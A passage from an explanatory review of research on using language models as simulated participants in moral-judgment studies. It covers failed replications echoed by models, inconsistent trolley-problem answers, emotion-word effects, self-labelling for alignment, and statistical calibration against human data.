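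Both studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Their correlations on reworded scenarios were about 0.5 in the first study and at least 0.89 in the second, so the choice of scenarios matters a great deal. Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning while keeping nearly all the words, which can mislead a model that relies on similar wording. The newer scenarios change the wording more freely.

The 2026 team also reanalysed the earlier scenarios. The models' average error was 1.08 points larger on Schröder and colleagues' rewordings than on the originals. Adjusting for how confusing people found each scenario reduced this gap to 0.63 points. Adjusting for how much people disagreed as well reduced it to 0.44, which is no longer statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no remaining gap and with one as large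 as before. Disagreement can also mean that a question is morally difficult, as Dillion and colleagues acknowledge, and a good substitute for people should handle difficult questions.

### Judging an act and choosing it

Another test of consistency is to ask about the same dilemma in different ways. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models three versions of the trolley problem. One asked whether it is morally permissible to turn a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. Another asked the model to choose between turning the trolley and doing nothing. In the third, an air traffic controller has cleared a light aircraft carrying only its pilot for an emergency landing when a plane carrying five people asks for the same runway. The controller can do nothing or give the runway to the larger plane.

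Each model answered each version 250 times, under a different persona each time. The table gives the results for seven of them.

| Model | Turning the trolley is permissible | Turns the trolley | Gives the runway to the larger plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 100% | 100% |
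| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53% | 1% | 61% |
| Aya-23 35B | 3% | 30% | 100% |

Qwen 2.5 7B usually called turning the trolley impermissible but always chose to turn it, which is hard to defend. Qwen 2.5 1.5B called turning it permissible about half the time but almost never chose to do it, which is consistent because an act can be permissible without being required.

The airport version differs more from the others than Schelb and colleagues suggest, because the controller must withdraw a permission already given to the pilot. People might hesitate to do that too, but the team did not test them. The order of the options also differed, with "Yes" first in the question about permissibility and "Do nothing" first in the other two. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, other researchers have found that models favour inaction in moral dilemmas and answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the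 questions are logically identical. A developer could therefore draw opposite conclusions about a model's values from two reasonable questions.

### Where alignment uses model answers

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values, and it still gets its moral information mainly from people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the principal method, in which developers train a model to produce outputs that human annotators rate highly. The report also calls positive human feedback a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour, because annotators make mistakes and have biases.

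*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that human annotators label outputs as good or bad according to a policy that tells them what to prefer, so their labels do not always reflect their own moral opinions. In AI feedback, a model does this labelling instead, and it too may only have to apply a written rule. If the rule forbids instructions for building a weapon, the model has to recognise such instructions without needing to predict how people would feel about them, so psychology findings that failed to replicate have little bearing on the task.

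The two tasks are sometimes hard to separate. A written rule against content that "most people would find degrading" still requires a prediction about people, so an echo could affect the training data.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, describe a clearer case of substitution, in which a model's own moral labels replace human ones in training. They used four models that had learned only to predict text. Each model had to label claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" as true or false. An algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization begins with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels to raise a score. In outline, the score is

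score = sum over all claims of log p(label of this claim, given the claim and all the other labels) − a penalty for contradictions

The probability p comes from the model. A set of labels scores well if the model assigns each label a high probability based on the other labels. This step uses no human labels.

Alizadeh and colleagues had all four models label a sample of 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgments. Each model's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time. They then trained each model on its own labels, and three of the four did slightly better than after training on human labels. But Llama 3.1 8B's labels were right only 60% of the time on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant, compared with about 50% for guessing.

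These scores show that the models have learned a good deal about ordinary moral opinion, but not whether the labels contain false shifts, and the algorithm has no obvious way to remove them. If a model always judged acts more harshly when the description included something disgusting, its labels would still be consistent with one another. Human labels would reveal the error only if someone compared matching descriptions with and without the disgusting detail.

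The same risk arises when a developer uses silicon sampling to simulate a panel and treats the totals as public opinion. GPT-4o reproduced the disgust finding, for instance, so a developer using that model could have attributed to the public a prejudice against gay couples that Many Labs 2 did not find.

### Ranking acts and predicting shifts

A model can rank acts almost perfectly and still be wrong about what changes people's judgments. Suppose that people's average ratings of many acts, on a scale from −4 to 4, have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and that mentioning something disgusting doesn't affect them. A model reproduces these averages exactly, except that it subtracts half a point when the description mentions something disgusting, which half of the descriptions do, for good and bad acts alike. The model's ratings would still correlate with people's at 0.995.

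In the 2026 scenarios, people's ratings of the same act had a standard deviation of about 1.35. The invented half-point shift would therefore have a d of about 0.37, large enough to look like an important psychological finding. A correlation of 0.95, the figure from 2023, is compatible with an invented shift of 1.6 points, or a d of 1.2.

This imaginary model would be useless to a researcher who wants to know whether disgust makes people judge more harshly. It would be much less harmful to a developer who only needs to know that assault is worse than rudeness. The false shift reverses the order of two acts only if the better act has the disgusting detail and is rated less than half a point better than the other. If the ratings are normally distributed and only one of the two descriptions mentions something disgusting, this happens in about 6% of pairs.

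Those pairs matter out of proportion to their number because a training signal adds the most information when both answers are defensible. A developer rarely needs help with easier comparisons, such as ranking murder below lying.

A developer may also not want a model to copy some real human biases, such as the framing effect. But reproducing an effect that failed to replicate is harder to justify, because it would give the model a bias that people do not appear to have.

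### Adding an emotion to the story

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) comes close to testing the disgust question directly. Saim and Jiang took 4,678 morally disputed situations from an online forum and added an emotion to each without changing the act. For example, "completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" became "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet", and another version replaced relief with sadness. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale of 1 to 7. Four people rated a random 100 of the situations.

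| | Average change with a positive emotion | Average change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| People | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The smallest models reacted most strongly. Disgust and anger lowered the models' ratings, as one might expect, whereas remorse raised them. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' systematic shifts, but four people are too few to establish this. These participants' individual changes for negative emotions ranged from −0.26 to +0.85. Treating them as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.50 to +0.99 for the average, which excludes Qwen 3 8B's shift but not those of the three other models in the table.

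The emotion also belongs to the person who acts, whereas psychologists usually ask whether disgust in the person judging makes the judgment harsher. An actor's feelings can be relevant, since remorse suggests that the person recognises a wrong. These results therefore do not reproduce a finding that failed to replicate, but they show how easily a few emotional words can change a small model's moral ratings.

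Such words can also affect rankings. A second set of scenarios used groups of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For instance, it is reasonable to expect dinner from a boyfriend on an anniversary, but not after cheating on him. Adding an emotion made the unreasonable claims score higher than the reasonable ones in up to 20% of groups for the worst model, and in 3–4% for GPT-5.1. All four claims received the same emotion, and an equal shift in every rating would have left the order unchanged, so the reversals must come from the emotion affecting some claims more than others or from general instability. Adding a neutral phrase of similar length would help distinguish these two explanations.

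### The right verdict with the wrong motives

In the same experiment, a model can also match the direction of one shift in people's judgments and produce another shift that people don't show. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), five models judged a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models rated the physician's moral character and possible motives from 1 to 6, and Wu and Dreher compared the ratings with published data from two groups of people. The table shows how the ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent. Its human data come from the group of 125 people who read the story as a recent event in their own team.

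| Rating | Change in people | Range of changes in the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Motive: duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Motive: wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Motive: hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Every model rated the whistleblower's character more highly, as people did. But every model also rated the whistleblower as more motivated to help others, which people did not, and even the smallest of these increases was outside the human confidence interval (−0.50 to 0.48). People rated the whistleblower as more hostile, while the models' hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently.

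The models thus produced a plausible effect that was absent in people, as they would if they were repeating a finding that failed to replicate, but no earlier study had claimed this effect. A developer who needed only a verdict on whistleblowing might not notice the discrepancy, but a psychologist who used the models to explain that verdict would probably conclude that observers admire whistleblowers for their kindness.

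Most evaluations would miss such errors. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on models' ethical competence from 2020 to 2025 and found that the papers focus mainly on whether models match human judgments in carefully chosen scenarios. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the reasons that people and models give as well as their final labels.

### Contested cases and lost variety

High average agreement can hide errors on the hardest cases, even when models are used only to rank acts. If a set of scenarios includes both rescues and assaults, a model can achieve a high correlation just by separating good from bad. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52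 of the situations. One model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages had 57 different values. Averages naturally take more values than single ratings, but when a model gives two acts the same score, that score cannot show which act people consider worse.

Agreement was also lower on opinions about family life, where societies differ. In 2026, Dillion and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B on survey data from 32 countries, released after both models' training cutoffs. The correlations between predicted and actual country averages were 0.60 and 0.50, well below the 0.93 or more that models reached on the moral scenarios. Some of this drop may reflect a narrower range of average answers. But both models were also more accurate for the United States than for Japan, so one overall score would not show whose opinions they predict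 badly.

An average also leaves out disagreement. If half of the public finds an act acceptable and half finds it seriously wrong, a rating in the middle describes almost nobody. Running a model repeatedly seldom recovers the split, because models tend to give uniform answers. Dillion and colleagues instead asked a model what share of people would choose each answer, or how widely the answers would vary. In both of their datasets, these methods generally matched the human spread better than repeated runs did.

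Giving the model personas helped less. When Llama 3.3 70B received the age, sex, religion and other details of real survey participants, its answers correlated with theirs at only 0.28. Simulated individuals may therefore make a poor panel even when the model has useful information about the population as a whole.

Models can also help identify contested cases. GPT-5's estimates of how much people would disagree about each scenario correlated with their actual disagreement (r = 0.53), so a developer could use them to decide which questions to send to human annotators. But GPT-5's confidence in its own ratings was unrelated to how far those ratings were from people's (r = −0.02). Selecting questions by predicted disagreement could miss a false shift on a question that people agree about.

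## Checking simulated results against people

Most quick checks cannot show whether people would respond as simulated participants did. For example, they would have missed GPT-4o's echo in the movie-star study, where the model chose the kiss more often when the kiss was unlikely. More runs would only have made the echo more statistically significant, and a comparison with the original paper would have seemed to confirm the model's result. Some researchers ask judges whether a model's answers look human, but a person could easily choose the kiss in either condition. The error is in the difference between the conditions, so finding it requires people's answers to both versions.

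### Trusting a model because of its record

In the most common approach, which Hullman and colleagues call "heuristic validation," researchers show that a model matches people on some experiments, then rely on it for related ones where they have no human data. For instance, one team found that models behaved much like people in certain trust games and concluded that researchers could use the models to study human trust more broadly.

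A good record says little about echoes unless it includes experiments in which people showed no effect.

The hypothesis tests from Hoq and Weninger's headline experiment of April 2026, in which all three models ran at temperature 0, illustrate the problem.

| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do ratings depend on whether a headline favours the rater's political side? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less | No |
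| Does an accuracy label change ratings? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation with people's rating changes across headlines, political groups and labels | | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Llama passes the test in the second row even though it reacts far too strongly to the label. Checking only direction and significance would not have revealed this overreaction. The experiment also could not reveal an echo, because all three of its hypotheses were true of people.

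Even accurate answers can produce a false effect. Suppose 49% of people choose the kiss in both conditions, while a model chooses it in 54% of runs when the kiss is unlikely and 44% when it is certain. The model is only five points off in each condition, and its errors average zero, but its results show a ten-point effect that doesn't exist in people. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy. An analysis based on those labels was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

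### Correcting the model with human answers

Statistical calibration does not assume that the model is right. Researchers combine many simulated answers with a smaller human sample, measure the model's average error where they have both, and subtract it:

corrected effect = M − (m − h)

Here M is the effect in the full simulated sample, m is the simulated effect for the cases that people also answered, and h is the human effect in those cases. The part in brackets is the model's average error.

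In the movie-star study, GPT-4o's effect at temperature 1.0 was 0.37, so M and m are both 0.37. The human effect, h, is −0.08, from Many Labs 2. The error is 0.37 − (−0.08) = 0.45, and the corrected effect is 0.37 − 0.45 = −0.08. (A real analysis would use percentages, because d is calculated with different standard deviations for people and models.) The correction removes the echo, but the model contributes nothing to the result, because the formula gives h whenever M equals m.

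The model can help if researchers match simulated participants to individual people. Suppose the people offered the unlikely kiss happened to be younger than the others, and the model correctly predicts that younger people choose the kiss more often. Then m will be larger than M, and the correction will lower the estimated human effect to account for the age difference.

A refinement called prediction-powered inference controls how much weight the model gets:

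corrected effect = h + λ × (M − m)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic correction, and setting it to 0 leaves out the model's results. Researchers choose the λ that gives the most precise estimate, so a poor model does little harm to the estimate in large samples.

The gains so far are small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were as precise as 11,275 human decisions at most, a gain of about 13%. In the simplest case, with unlimited simulated answers, n people are worth

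n ÷ (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the model's predictions and individual people's answers within a condition. A gain of 13% corresponds to an r of about 0.35, and doubling the effective sample would take an r of 0.71. The correlation of 0.28 that Llama 3.3 70B reached with real survey participants would add about 9%.

Calibration also needs enough people to estimate the model's error reliably. A sample that large may be enough to answer the question without the model.

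Researchers can also run an ordinary experiment on people and use the model only to predict each person's answer from information collected beforehand. They then adjust for the prediction as they would for age or education. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) and *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) both explain that this does not bias the estimated effect, even if the predictions are bad. The model's errors cannot create an apparent effect, because every outcome comes from a person. But the benefit may again be small. In a test on a technology platform, the first paper found that the model's predictions added little to what users' past behaviour showed.

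### Corrections borrowed from other experiments

GPT-4o's errors differ greatly between experiments, so researchers can't save work by measuring its error once and reusing it for calibration. At temperature 1.0, its effect was 0.12 too high in the goal-pursuit study and 0.35 too low in the classroom study. Applying the first error to the movie-star study would give a corrected effect of 0.25, which is still an echo. Applying the second would give 0.72, almost as large as the effect in the original study.

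A correction also depends on the model's settings. GPT-4o's movie-star effect was only 0.16 at temperature 0.1, so subtracting the error measured at temperature 1.0 would give −0.29, a much larger reversal than people showed.

Calibrating on published results is worse, because it can build a false finding into the correction. If a researcher had used the original movie-star study (d = 0.74) as the human benchmark, GPT-4o's error would appear to be 0.37 − 0.74 = −0.37, and the "corrected" effect would be 0.74. This would double the simulated effect, and the researcher would report the result as calibrated against people. Hullman and colleagues note that few of the validation studies they examined considered errors in the human results. A benchmark should therefore come from large replications or new data, including experiments that found no effect.

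*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out when a correction learned from one set of human data will work on another. It makes two main assumptions. The first is that the model's answer, together with what is known about the person, captures everything about the experimental condition that affects the person's answer. The second is that the relationship between simulated and human answers stays the same in the new setting. Researchers can test the first assumption on past experiments, but passing those tests does not show that it holds for a new experiment, which is why Persson and colleagues call experiments on models "correct only by assumption".

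They also tried the method on real headline tests from the website Upworthy. In 417 tests, visitors saw either a headline phrased as a question or one that was not. Question headlines lowered the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's predicted click rates differed by 0.045 points, 39% of the human effect. The team then calibrated the predictions on human clicks from other tests in the archive. The two most flexible calibration methods raised the difference to 0.072 and 0.079 points.

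The calibrated estimates still miss about a third of the human effect, even though the human data came from the same website and the same kind of test. Persson and colleagues describe this as closing the gap because the remaining differences are not statistically significant. The model also underestimated the effect, whereas models usually exaggerate effects. Multiplying its prediction by 0.56, the factor that best fitted GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments, would therefore have made it less accurate.

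### Choosing among hundreds of set-ups

Researchers can also get the result they want by choosing how to run the simulation. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, by Jamie Cummins, measures how much these choices can change the result. In the human data, 85 people filled in two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The correlation between scores on the two questionnaires was 0.26.

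Cummins simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, using nine models. The 232 set-ups that gave a usable correlation produced values from −0.40 to 0.78. With 85 participants, a correlation beyond about 0.21 in either direction is statistically significant. A researcher could therefore have reported a positive relationship, a negative one or none, and defended the set-up in each case.

Small changes to the set-up altered the conclusion. The most accurate set-up used GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. The correlation was 0.00 at temperature 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Set-ups that ranked people more accurately on the first questionnaire tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the two questionnaires.

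Researchers have the same freedom when they simulate findings that failed to replicate. In Saynova and colleagues' simulations of the goal-pursuit study, some settings reproduced the original effect, others gave null results, and one reversed the effect. A researcher could run every setting and report just one that reproduced the effect.

One remedy is to choose the set-up using half of the human data and test it on the other half. When Cummins did this with the questionnaires, the chosen set-up was off by 0.003 in the first half but by 0.38 in the second. The small human sample explains much of this failure. Random halves of the 85 people typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulations differed from people (0.26). In the second study, which used 500 people, the chosen set-up's agreement with human data fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

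Cummins also recommends that researchers state the purpose, the human benchmark and the measure of success before running the simulation, and report results for every plausible set-up. Reporting every set-up would reveal when a simulated result depends on one particular combination of settings. It would not reveal an error that all the set-ups share, such as GPT-4o's preference for the unlikely kiss at all three temperatures.

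### Simulation as a pilot study

The strongest case for simulated participants is that they make a cheap pilot study. Researchers try many designs on a model, then test the most promising on people. Hullman and colleagues call this "simulate-then-validate". Simulations may also reveal confusing instructions before any volunteer sees them. If a simulated result only echoes the published literature, testing it may waste a human study, but the result does not become a published finding unless the human study happens to agree with it.

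Suppose a team has 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. The model shows the predicted effect for 8 of the true ones and for 36 of the 90 false ones, so 36 of the 44 simulated findings are false. The team then tests all 44 on people, in studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 2.5% chance of a false positive in the predicted direction. On average, about six true findings and one false one would remain.

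Testing all 100 hypotheses on people would have found eight true effects and about two false ones. The pilot saves 56 human studies but loses one or two discoveries. The saving depends on how often the model shows the predicted effect when the hypothesis is false. If it did so for 72 of the 90 false hypotheses, the team would still have to run 80 human studies.

If a team tests only the effects that a model shows, the real effects it misses are likely to be small. In one set of simulated social interactions that Hullman and colleagues describe, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both errors were on smaller effects. Many real effects in social science are small, so the team could miss them repeatedly.

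The human study must also be large enough to show whether the model's prediction is wrong. If the movie-star effect were really 0.37, a study of about 230 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Because models often overestimate effects, it would be more cautious to assume an effect of about 0.21, a little over half as large, and recruit about 730 people. If the result were then close to the −0.08 found in Many Labs 2, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.23 to 0.07, which would rule out even an effect of 0.21.

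Hullman and colleagues and Saynova and colleagues both suggest using simulations to decide which published findings to replicate first. An echo does more harm in this use, because a finding that the model reproduces would move down the list. GPT-4o would have made the movie-star finding look like a low priority. Adding some randomly chosen findings to the list would help researchers discover such mistakes.

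In most fields, nobody yet knows how reliably models rank designs. Hullman and colleagues propose that laboratories routinely report how they used simulations along with the final human results. If laboratories also tested some designs the model ranked low, these reports would show how many real effects it misses as well as how many false ones it predicts.
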